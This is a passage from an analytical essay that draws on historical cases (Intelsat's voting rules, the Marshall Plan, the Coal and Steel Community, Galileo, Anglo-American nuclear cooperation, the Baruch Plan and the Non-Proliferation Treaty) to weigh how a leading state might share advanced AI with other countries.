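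The US government wanted to win over poorer countries before the Soviet Union did, and fairness had little to do with its decision to share ownership. A network imposed by Washington would have made poor propaganda. The telephone company AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, was planning its own network, which would mostly have served rich countries. Its satellites would have flown in lower orbits and needed expensive ground stations. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, partly because poorer countries could afford the simpler ground stations.

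European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology. They still had leverage because a telephone call between countries needed a ground station at each end, so the United States needed other countries to build stations or let Americans build them. The international body that allocated radio frequencies also gave each country one vote. The Europeans bargained as a bloc, and the United States responded by insisting that Canada, Japan and Australia join the talks as a counterweight.

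The United States still needed partners as its satellite technology improved, because someone in another country had to receive the call. But an AI system that runs factories at home may need no foreign partner.

### The 1964 voting rules

The founders signed an interim agreement, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the quotas in the agreement add up to 100% only if it was 61%. Negotiators based the quotas on telephone traffic, including long-distance domestic calls, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share.

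The United States could win every vote on ordinary matters alone, but on fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, it also needed the support of members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed another 4% from Europe, and the Europeans could block these decisions if they voted together.

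But for the main decisions about building the first global system, that veto lasted only 60 days. After that, the United States needed just 8.5% of the votes from other members, a figure evidently chosen to match the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans, with 30.5%, could delay a contract or a launch for two months but couldn't stop it. Walking out would not have helped, because the quorum for a meeting was also the American vote plus 8.5%.

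New members could together take at most 17% of the votes, drawn proportionally from everyone else's quotas, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6%. Canada, Japan and Australia would also lose votes, so the United States would eventually need at least one more supporter to reach 8.5%, though it would have more countries to choose from.

Forethought reports that the governing committee made most decisions unanimously. The Americans may have compromised to avoid divisive votes, or the Europeans may have seen little point in forcing votes they would lose.

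Comsat also had influence beyond its votes. It managed the system, prepared the budgets and selected contractors, although the committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. The agreement required Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable. Few foreign companies could match the American ones. By the early 1970s, the United States had supplied about 52% of Intelsat's capital but received about 92% of its spending. The other members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for the Intelsat system.

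### How American control shrank

The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' bargaining position. The Americans cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and were willing to give up later influence to control them. If AI instead makes the leader stronger over time, the leader's partners would be wrong to accept poor terms now in the hope of better ones later.

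The interim agreement set 1 January 1970 as the target date for the permanent terms, but its rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them. That happened only in February 1973, so the Americans kept their majority three years longer than planned. MacAskill's treaty also postpones the permanent settlement. Its members would need to agree in advance what happens if they miss the deadline, because a default that suits the leader gives it a reason to delay.

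The permanent rules appear in a treaty that the United Nations published as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). They greatly reduced American control:

| | Interim rules, from 1964 | Permanent rules, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61%, falling to no less than about half | In proportion to use, up to 40% |
| Could the US pass a measure alone? | Yes, on ordinary matters | No |
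| Could the US block a measure alone? | Yes | Not if nearly all the other governors supported it |
| Who managed the system? | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Could members build separate international systems? | No | Yes, after consulting Intelsat |

A board of about 20 governors now ran Intelsat. Most governors represented either one large member or a group of smaller ones. To pass, an important measure needed either two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however few votes they had. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route by itself, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

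If a member's share of the votes exceeded 40%, the other governors divided the excess equally, but the member still paid its full share of the costs. Bostrom's share classes would do the reverse, letting some investors pay little and control a great deal. Every country also had one vote in an assembly, but on most policy questions the assembly could only make recommendations.

Intelsat required each member to hold a share of the investment equal to its share of the traffic, so a country with 5% of the traffic held 5% of the investment. Countries gained shares and votes as their share of the traffic grew, without having to negotiate for them. By 1996, Intelsat had 139 members and the American share had fallen to 19%, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996).

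In AI, the same formula could concentrate power instead of spreading it, because most computing capacity is already in the United States. If the American economy outgrew the others, ownership based on use would give the United States more votes every year. Other countries would need fixed minimum shares, or a cap on any one member's votes like Intelsat's.

### Why Intelsat became a private company

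Intelsat held a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, then lost customers to regional satellites, private companies and undersea fibre-optic cables. The United States authorised private competitors in 1984. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rates, so when competition forced it to cut prices on busy routes between rich countries, poorer countries paid less too. According to Forethought, rich countries no longer wanted to support this system, and the end of the Cold War removed the United States' main reason for doing so.

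Developing countries were the most reluctant to change Intelsat. GAO found that many of them doubted private companies would provide the same essential services. A US Treasury official replied that no private company had ever refused to serve a country. A US Senate report argued that no company in a competitive market should have the legal privileges of an intergovernmental body. According to the legal scholar Katkin, Congress mandated privatisation in 2000. It began in 2001, when nearly all of Intelsat's assets were due to pass to a holding company in Bermuda, according to SpaceNews, and was largely complete by 2005.

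The United States held 19% of the investment, too little to impose this through Intelsat's voting rules, but Congress could threaten to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market. Votes are therefore an incomplete measure of a leading country's influence, because it can also use its domestic law against a shared organisation.

### Satellites shared, rockets withheld

The United States was much less willing to share its rockets. The 1964 agreement required contractors to disclose their inventions to Intelsat's members, but exempted launchers. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead. Forethought notes that a 1965 presidential directive prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States.

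This policy affected Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites built by France and West Germany. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, they were meant to compete with Intelsat. The two countries needed American rockets because Europe's attempt to build its own had failed. NASA agreed to launch the satellites only if they were used for experiments and humanitarian work, not commercially, which ended the plan for a European competitor. It launched them in December 1974 and August 1975.

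By then, Europe had already decided to build another rocket, Ariane, which ten countries approved on 31 July 1973. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* says the dispute over Symphonie prompted the programme. ArianeGroup makes the rocket, so it has an interest in a story about European independence. Hubert Curien, a former head of the French and European space agencies, was more cautious. In Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, he says Symphonie helped to bring about Ariane along with many other projects.

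Curien's version is more plausible. Europe had to decide what would follow its failed rocket in any case. Dubois's *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis* links that failure to Europe's reliance on an American launch. The dispute over Symphonie strengthened the argument for independence by showing that the United States would use its control of launches to protect Intelsat from competition.

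Ariane first flew in 1979. Intelsat became a customer, with an order that a recollection in Via Satellite (2026) dates to 1977. In 1986, when an Ariane carrying an Intelsat satellite was lost, the Los Angeles Times reported that Ariane was the American space shuttle's main competitor (*Europe Satellite-Orbiter Falters and Is Destroyed*). The United States had won the argument over Symphonie, but its restrictions had helped create a rival in a more valuable business.

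France and Germany had votes in Intelsat, but these gave them no say over American rockets. A country with votes over the release of an AI model could be just as powerless if the leading country refused to supply the chips needed to run it. The Europeans were also fortunate that rockets improved slowly. Their own rocket, Ariane, took six years to reach its first flight and was still useful, whereas a frontier AI model would be badly out of date after six years.

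### The Marshall Plan: aid with conditions

Between 1948 and the early 1950s, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, mostly as grants. It wanted prosperous trading partners and feared that poverty would help communist parties. The recipients had to plan their recovery together and reduce barriers to trade with one another. Governments that sold aid goods put the proceeds into a special account and needed American agreement to spend them.

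The recipients could not vote on how much aid Congress approved, but they could resist some American demands. The United States wanted much closer economic integration than Britain would accept, and the organisation the recipients set up remained weaker than Washington had hoped. The recipients' weakness gave them some bargaining power, because a threat to cut off France or Italy was hard to believe when the aid was meant to keep communists out of government there.

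The Netherlands had less protection. After Dutch forces attacked the Indonesian republic in December 1948, the United States suspended aid intended for Dutch-controlled Indonesia, and some senators wanted to stop aid to the Netherlands itself. The Dutch recognised Indonesia's independence a year later, although guerrilla resistance and pressure from the United Nations also contributed. Many people would approve of how the United States used its leverage, but it could have applied the same pressure for a worse cause.

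Historians disagree about how much Marshall Plan aid contributed to Europe's recovery. Alan Milward argued in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984) that the recovery had begun before the aid arrived, and that the money mainly let governments keep importing machinery and other goods. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen agreed in *The Marshall Plan: History's Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program* (1991) that the sums were too small to explain Europe's rapid growth. They gave more credit to the conditions attached to the aid, which encouraged governments to stabilise their finances and rely more on markets.

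If DeLong and Eichengreen are right, the Marshall Plan succeeded largely because the United States influenced its recipients. That supports conditional aid from a leader whose advice is good, but it does not show that aid protects countries from domination. Still, the recipients kept what they built. A French power station that ran on American equipment went on producing electricity after the aid ended, whereas an aid-funded subscription to an American AI model would stop working once nobody paid for it.

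### Joint control of coal and steel

The European Coal and Steel Community resembled the commitment problem more closely, because its members expected one of them to grow stronger. In 1950, the occupying powers still limited West Germany's steel production, and an international authority controlled exports from the Ruhr, its main industrial region. France knew these restrictions would not last. Its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, so that neither country could easily prepare for war against the other. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg also joined, and the Community began work in 1952.

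France gave up some of its advantages as an occupying power, and West Germany accepted limits on its future freedom. In return, West Germany gained equal status and was freed from most of the controls that applied only to it. A High Authority of nine people, with no more than two from any country, ran the Community. It could fine companies, forbid unfair pricing and block mergers. It made most decisions by majority vote, so West Germany could be outvoted on matters affecting its own industry. France had secured these terms while West Germany still needed something from it, as a weakening country should do according to the bargaining models.

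The Community was less powerful in practice. When there was too much coal in 1959, the High Authority asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the member governments refused. John Gillingham's *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe* (1991) is sceptical of the Community's record as an economic regulator and notes that large steel companies re-emerged in the Ruhr. It gives the Community more credit for settling the political dispute between France and West Germany.

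It is even harder to say how much the Community contributed to peace. France and West Germany also faced a common Soviet threat, had American troops nearby and belonged to the same military alliance from 1955. Germany was divided and much weaker than in 1939. Any of these could have prevented a war without joint control of coal and steel. A single pair of countries is not enough to separate these causes, but statistical studies of trade and war can compare many pairs.

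The case is also a poor guide to AI because the United States was involved. It supported the Community and was stronger than any member, so it could discourage members from breaking their promises. If the United States led an AI agreement, no country would be in the same position to restrain it.

The treaty expired in 2002 after its full 50-year term, but by then coal and steel had lost much of their importance for war. Nuclear weapons had changed how countries defended themselves, and oil had replaced much of the coal. Joint control of AI chips could also outlast its usefulness if developers learned to train dangerous models with far less computing power.

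### Galileo: the price of not depending on a free signal

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is free for civilians everywhere. An additional user costs the United States nothing, and American companies have made a great deal of money from products that use GPS. But the American military controls the satellites. Until May 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the signal in a particular region. Other countries had no say in these decisions.

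European governments approved their own civilian-controlled satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002. The United States had objected that one of Galileo's planned signals might overlap with its new military GPS signal, in which case it could not jam Galileo in a war without also jamming its own signal. In 2004, the Europeans agreed to change the signal, and the two sides agreed to make their civilian services work together. By planning an independent system, the Europeans had gained a place in negotiations that they did not have as users of GPS.

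Galileo took a long time to build. A plan for private companies to pay much of the cost collapsed in 2007, and European taxpayers took over. The first services began in December 2016, after roughly €10 billion of public spending. Europe had used GPS throughout and never lost general access to it, so critics could reasonably say that taxpayers had paid to duplicate it.

Governments funded Galileo partly for independence, but also to create work for their aerospace companies and make navigation more accurate. Still, Galileo shows that wealthy allies may pay a great deal to avoid relying on a service that someone else can withdraw, even when the supplier also protects them militarily. Having two systems also gives users a backup. When Galileo's main services failed for almost a week in July 2019, users could fall back on GPS.

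Shared ownership can create a similar dependence. Britain helped pay for Galileo, but after it voted to leave the European Union, the EU excluded it from developing the encrypted service for governments and armed forces. Britain considered building its own system but abandoned the plan in 2020. An ally that left Belfield's AI partnership could lose its investment in the same way.

Galileo is an encouraging precedent only for technologies that change slowly. Drivers can still use its satellites to find their position, even though they arrived two decades after GPS. An independent AI system with the same delay would probably be useless against the leader's latest models. Countries could instead keep a less capable system as a backup, but it would protect them only if it could run their essential services while they were cut off from the leader's models.

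### Were these cases chosen because they worked?

A search for precedents tends to find the successful ones, because failed proposals leave no organisation to study. Forethought presents Intelsat as a proof of concept, and it does show that a leading state can share an important technology, but not how often this happens. Estimating the frequency would require a list of the occasions on which leading states considered sharing such a technology, including those on which they refused, and Forethought does not provide one.

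In 1952, the same six countries that shared control of coal and steel signed a treaty to create a European Defence Community, which would have placed much of their armed forces under common control. The French parliament stopped the plan in 1954. Studying only the Coal and Steel Community would make these governments look far more willing to share power than they were.

Comparing what the same governments shared with what they withheld is more informative than counting successes, because it shows that they were much less willing to share when doing so threatened a military advantage. The six countries that pooled their coal and steel did not agree on a common army. The United States shared satellite technology but protected its rockets, and it offered the world a civilian GPS signal while keeping a separate one for its military.

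This is a serious problem for AI because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate. A model that finds and repairs weaknesses in a hospital's software may also help an attacker exploit them. The leading country could offer others a restricted model but would keep the full one for itself. Nuclear technology is a harder and more relevant test, since governments have tried to share reactors without sharing weapons.

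None of the technologies in these cases seemed likely to let one country dominate the world. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at over $600 billion. It suggests that larger gains could make a deal easier, because even a small share would be valuable. But larger gains also make it more tempting to break the deal. Intelsat gives little guidance about which effect would be stronger, because seizing it would not have given the United States world dominance.

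The United States of the late 1940s is a better comparison. It was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949 and had by far the largest economy, yet it chose to give aid and form alliances. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the United States accepted institutional limits on its power to reassure weaker countries that it would neither dominate nor abandon them. But it also needed those countries as allies against the Soviet Union, and that rivalry was a major reason for both the Marshall Plan and Intelsat. American support for Intelsat weakened when the rivalry ended, and support for sharing AI might weaken too if the United States stopped fearing China.

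## Historical cases of sharing nuclear technology

The history of nuclear technology bears on two fears about sharing advanced AI. One is that the leading country will break its promises once it no longer needs its partners. The United States did this to Britain in 1946, when it ended the partnership that had built the first atomic bombs. The other fear is that sharing spreads dangerous technology. India and Pakistan both developed nuclear weapons with the help of foreign technology meant for peaceful use.

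### Britain and the wartime bomb

Britain started ahead of the United States. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. By 1941 Britain had the world's first project to design an atomic bomb, and its findings helped persuade the Americans to take the idea seriously. President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that autumn, but the British responded coolly because they believed they were ahead. Within a year the American project was much larger, and its managers saw little reason to share it. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early work was a dwindling asset.

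Churchill therefore had less to offer when he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943, though the Americans still wanted British scientists. Under the terms given in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials.

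In return, Britain let the US president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war. The agreement also limited what Britain could learn. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange results freely, but the two countries would share information about building and running large plants only where this helped to finish the bomb sooner. Britain would need that information for a programme of its own.

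In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy, for both military and commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries decided to end it. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers again called for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how this cooperation broke down within months. By April 1946 Britain had announced plans for large reactors to make plutonium, a material used in bombs, and wanted American help to build them. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant anything more when he signed.

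Congress ended most of the remaining nuclear cooperation in August 1946. The Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, barred American officials from giving other countries information about making nuclear materials or weapons. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist had made sharing look reckless. Congress also did not know that the act broke a promise the president had made in the Quebec Agreement, which the two leaders had kept secret. A president's private assurance about AI would have the same weakness, since Congress could break it without knowing it existed.

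### What changed American policy

After the McMahon Act, Britain still controlled uranium that the United States needed. Since July 1946 the two countries had split all new uranium ore equally. According to Arneson, Britain soon had far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened negotiations in late 1947, mainly to obtain Britain's stocks and a larger share of future supplies from the Belgian Congo.

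The January 1948 deal gave the Americans most of the uranium ore. Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, but the Americans interpreted those areas more narrowly than Britain wanted. The deal also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over the use of the bomb. The Americans had resumed negotiations because they wanted the ore, but Britain accepted little in return for it. Britain badly needed American money, and some senators wanted to make Marshall Plan aid depend on it giving up its ore and its veto. A country that controls a chokepoint in AI may find it hard to use if it relies on the lead state for something more urgent.

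After the McMahon Act restricted nuclear sharing, British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The government hoped that having a bomb would restore the partnership, but the United States tested its first hydrogen device the next month, which left Britain several years behind again. Congress relaxed the law slightly in 1954 but still did not allow any exchange of weapon designs.

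The decisive change came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. Soviet rockets would soon be able to reach American cities, and the United States wanted help from its allies' scientists again. Within three weeks, President Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change the law. Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test came in November, too late to have caused that promise, although Britain's earlier progress probably helped.

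Britain's own weapons work affected how much it received. A new law let the United States share nuclear weapon designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own, and only Britain qualified. The two countries signed a defence agreement in July 1958 that remains in force. France, which tested its first bomb in 1960, got nothing comparable.

Britain's experience gives some support to both sides of the argument about giving other countries a stake. The United States broke its 1944 promise within two years, even though Britain was a close ally that had contributed to the project from the start. But Britain regained the partnership 12 years later, when the United States needed it and Britain had something valuable to contribute. If AI lets the leading state extend its lead quickly, its former partners may not have 12 years to rebuild their position.

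The renewed partnership was also unequal. Britain cancelled its main ballistic missile in 1960 and planned to rely on an American missile called Skybolt, which the United States cancelled in 1962. Macmillan had to persuade President Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead.

### The Baruch Plan

While the Americans were refusing to help Britain build reactors, they were offering to put the whole technology under international control. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could contribute to a weapon, including uranium mining, and would license and inspect the less dangerous ones. The plan drew on an American report that concluded that nuclear power and nuclear weapons needed essentially the same industry, so inspectors alone could not stop countries from using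 a power industry to make weapons.

Baruch added that a country that broke the rules must face punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to avoid being punished. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its knowledge, but in stages, and only once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its counterproposal would have banned nuclear weapons, destroyed existing ones within three months, and left inspection until later. The commitment problem affected both sides. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to stop their own weapons work and open their country to inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs. If the process then broke down, the United States would still have its monopoly and know much more about Soviet industry. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would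 have given up their bombs with no assurance that inspectors would ever be let in.

Another obstacle was that America's friends would have held most of the seats on the authority, and giving up the veto would have removed the Soviet Union's main protection at the United Nations. Nor did it help that the United States carried out two nuclear tests in the Pacific during the talks. The Soviet bomb programme was already under way, with excellent information from spies, and Stalin probably wanted his own bomb too much to accept any version of the plan. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go further without Soviet consent.

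The plan also gave American officials a reason not to keep their promises to Britain. Arneson reports that in the spring of 1946 they argued that a new agreement with Britain might have to be made public and could upset the UN talks. A lead state can use an ambitious plan for sharing with everyone as a reason to delay a smaller commitment it has already made.

MacAskill's international AGI project could face the same dispute over who goes first. China could join only after the United States and its partners had set the project up, and would then have to stop training its own frontier models. Chinese leaders would reasonably ask what they could do if the project later shut them out. The multi-sovereign deterrence plan deals with this better because its members would have off switches from the beginning.

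### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect. That December, Eisenhower proposed the programme that became Atoms for Peace. Governments would contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became an important supplier of nuclear material. It mainly gave technical help and inspected facilities to check that nobody was diverting material to weapons.

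Countries shared nuclear technology mostly through bilateral agreements. In the 1960s, for example, the United States gave Iran a research reactor and weapons-grade uranium to fuel it. Fuhrmann's *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, a 2008 dissertation, finds that suppliers mostly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Countries trying to build nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive help, and countries that had legally renounced them were less likely. Suppliers used the technology to win friends, and this often mattered more to them than the risk of spreading nuclear weapons.

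The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was meant to improve the terms on which countries shared nuclear technology. It recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear materials. In return, members got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

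The Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to disarm had no deadline and no penalty. The five nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century later, although the United States and Russia have far fewer than at their Cold War peak. The other members once had some leverage, because the treaty was due to last 25 years and they could have made renewal conditional on faster disarmament. They gave up that leverage in 1995 by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. Countries that accept limits on their own AI in return for benefits would do well to keep an expiry date, provided they could accept the consequences of letting the agreement lapse.

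India never joined the treaty. Canada had agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water for it. India promised to use both peacefully, but neither supplier insisted on regular inspections. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. Yet in 2005 the United States agreed to resume nuclear trade with India, which still had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. According to Fuhrmann, the United States mainly wanted India's help in balancing the power of China.

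Pakistan got its most important nuclear technology by theft. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges together, through a company called Urenco. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the proportion of uranium-235. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan in 1975, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

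All three of Urenco's governments kept their commitments, and the leak came through a contractor's employee. A joint AI project would have more staff, sites and contractors than a national one, each a possible source of leaks. But national projects leak too. Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and so did Theodore Hall, an American.

### Does civilian nuclear help lead to weapons?

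India and Pakistan show that sharing can contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, but not how often it does. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor increased this risk. Fuhrmann argues that the help gives a country experts and equipment that make a bomb easier to build, and creates nuclear agencies that may push for one.

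Nicholas Miller reached a different conclusion in his 2017 article *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, which examined whether countries with nuclear power stations were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built, started building or inherited power reactors and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the countries that pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, only five had begun building a power reactor first (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), and only Argentina already had one in operation.

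Miller then compared the chance that a country would start a weapons programme in any given year from 1954 to 2000:

| Country's situation that year | Observations (one country in one year) | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor in operation | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor in operation | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor in operation or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
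| Power reactor in operation or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

Countries with a working reactor look slightly less likely to start a weapons programme than other countries, but more than twice as likely if the comparison includes reactors under construction. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual level. Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build whether or not they have nuclear power. When Miller allowed for this, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 1.4 times as high with a reactor in operation or under construction, and about 7 times as high with a basic level of industry. The effect of reactors was not statistically significant in any of the nine versions of his analysis.

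These results rest on very few events. The percentages in the table imply about 15 new weapons programmes, only four of them in countries with a power reactor operating or under construction. One of the four is Iran, which had already suspended work on its reactor when it began its weapons programme. Without Iran, the 0.51% figure falls to about 0.38%. Miller acknowledges that his tests might miss a real effect, though he thinks they would have detected a large one.

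There is even less evidence on whether having a nuclear energy programme affects a country's chances of success when it seeks nuclear weapons. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that sought weapons alongside an energy programme have acquired them, compared with three of the eight that sought them without one. North Korea is hard to classify because construction of a power reactor there began in 2002 and stopped a year later. If it counts as having an energy programme, the figures become five out of ten and two out of seven.

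Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann's agreements cover training, research reactors and other kinds of help, and over 20 countries signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors. India took the plutonium for its 1974 test from a research reactor, so his results don't show how dangerous it is to supply one.

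Fuhrmann's dissertation found that suppliers favoured countries that already wanted the bomb, so some of the link he found between help and weapons may exist because weapons programmes led countries to get help. Critics soon challenged his article in *Correspondence*, a set of replies by Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) in the same journal. In a book, Matthew Kroenig linked proliferation to a narrower category of assistance, consisting of bomb designs and the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

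Miller accepts that power reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that other governments have usually offset this by watching closely and threatening to cut off supplies. To test whether they watched more closely, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking the bomb. The Americans underestimated progress in 15% of cases when the country had a nuclear energy programme and 52% when it didn't. But they overestimated it in 48% of cases when there was a programme and 15% when there wasn't, so nuclear power seems to have made them more suspicious without making them more accurate. Countries seeking the bomb were also about three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had an energy programme.

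This protection depends on suppliers being willing to enforce their rules. The United States never threatened France with sanctions over its bomb, and it waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities in the region. Suppliers were also slow to tighten the rules. The United States did not make its nuclear exports conditional on inspection of all the recipient's nuclear sites until 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not do so until 1992.

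Refusing to share civilian nuclear technology would not have stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea acquired them without a working civilian power programme, and Iraq came close through a largely secret effort in the 1980s. American intelligence missed much of Iraq's progress partly because it assumed that Iraq would need a foreign reactor. The objection that sharing spreads dangerous capabilities is therefore strong for enrichment plants and expertise, but much weaker for power stations under inspection.

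### Sharing electricity instead of enrichment

A country can have nuclear electricity without learning to make the fuel. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, while a bomb needs about 90%. But the same centrifuges can produce both, so a country that enriches its own fuel is close to being able to make bomb material. Buying fuel avoids this. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country can even host an enrichment plant without learning the technology. Urenco's plant in the United States uses "black box" centrifuges whose workings the company doesn't disclose to the host country.

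Sharing nuclear technology limits the spread of weapons by keeping the buyer dependent on the seller. Taiwan started a nuclear weapons programme and soon afterwards began building power stations that used American fuel. At a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials present said they had to accept American demands because nuclear power would soon provide half of the island's electricity. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, and so did South Korea under similar pressure. In both cases the United States also threatened to withdraw military protection and aid, so fuel was only part of the reason.

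Sweden came to depend on American nuclear supplies almost by accident. It had designed its nuclear energy programme to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. But its reactors used American heavy water, and Swedish officials later concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States kept the price of that uranium low to encourage countries to choose it.

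Most people would be glad that US leverage helped stop Taiwan, South Korea and Sweden from building the bomb, but the United States could have used that leverage to demand something else. The safest way of sharing nuclear power gave the recipients electricity but also gave the supplier leverage over them. Revocable access to AI models would give the supplier similar leverage.

Other countries can reduce this dependence without acquiring the full technology. If a country has several suppliers, no single one can cut it off. The IAEA has also kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019 for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons. Governments could similarly keep a capable AI model in a neutral country, ready to run the hospitals and tax offices of any member that loses access, without members needing to hold the weights.

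Money is simpler to share because it carries no technical knowledge and the giver cannot cut it off once it has been spent. However, a recipient could still use it to buy chips.

### Where software differs from uranium

Inspectors can check for stolen plutonium by weighing what remains, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. But copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector might find nothing missing. Even if the owner recovers the copy, the thief may already have passed on others.

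Copying software also saves much more time than copying a centrifuge design. Khan's stolen designs spared Pakistan years of research, but Pakistan still had to buy special parts, build factories and learn to run them, and took roughly a decade to get close to a bomb. A group that stole a model's weights could use the model the same day if it had enough chips.

Computing power is AI's nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, because few companies make the best chips and inspectors can count the chips. But controlling chips is less reliable than controlling uranium, because AI developers regularly find ways to get the same performance from less computing, while no discovery will reduce the material needed for a nuclear explosion to a few grams.

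The line between a finished service and a dangerous capability is also less clear in AI than in nuclear power. A city cannot use the electricity from a nuclear power station to make a bomb, but a company that buys access to an AI model could ask it for help with a cyberattack or train a weaker model on its answers. The supplier can screen requests and block suspicious customers, but it would have to do this for millions of users and would sometimes miss an attack.

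A country that lost its nuclear fuel supplier had time to look for another, because a power reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings and its owner can store spare fuel. By contrast, an AI company can stop serving a foreign government within minutes.

Models are easy to copy, which is an advantage if the main worry is that the lead state will break its promises. After 1946 Britain kept what its scientists knew but lost nearly everything that required American cooperation. A country with its own copy of a model could keep using it whatever the United States decided, as long as it had the chips to run it. The lead state could reduce the risk of sharing by handing over older models, after developers have had time to study their dangers. Each model would lose value as newer ones appeared, and would be worth having only if it was better than those anyone can already download for free.

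## Studies of economic dependence: does it restrain states or give them leverage?

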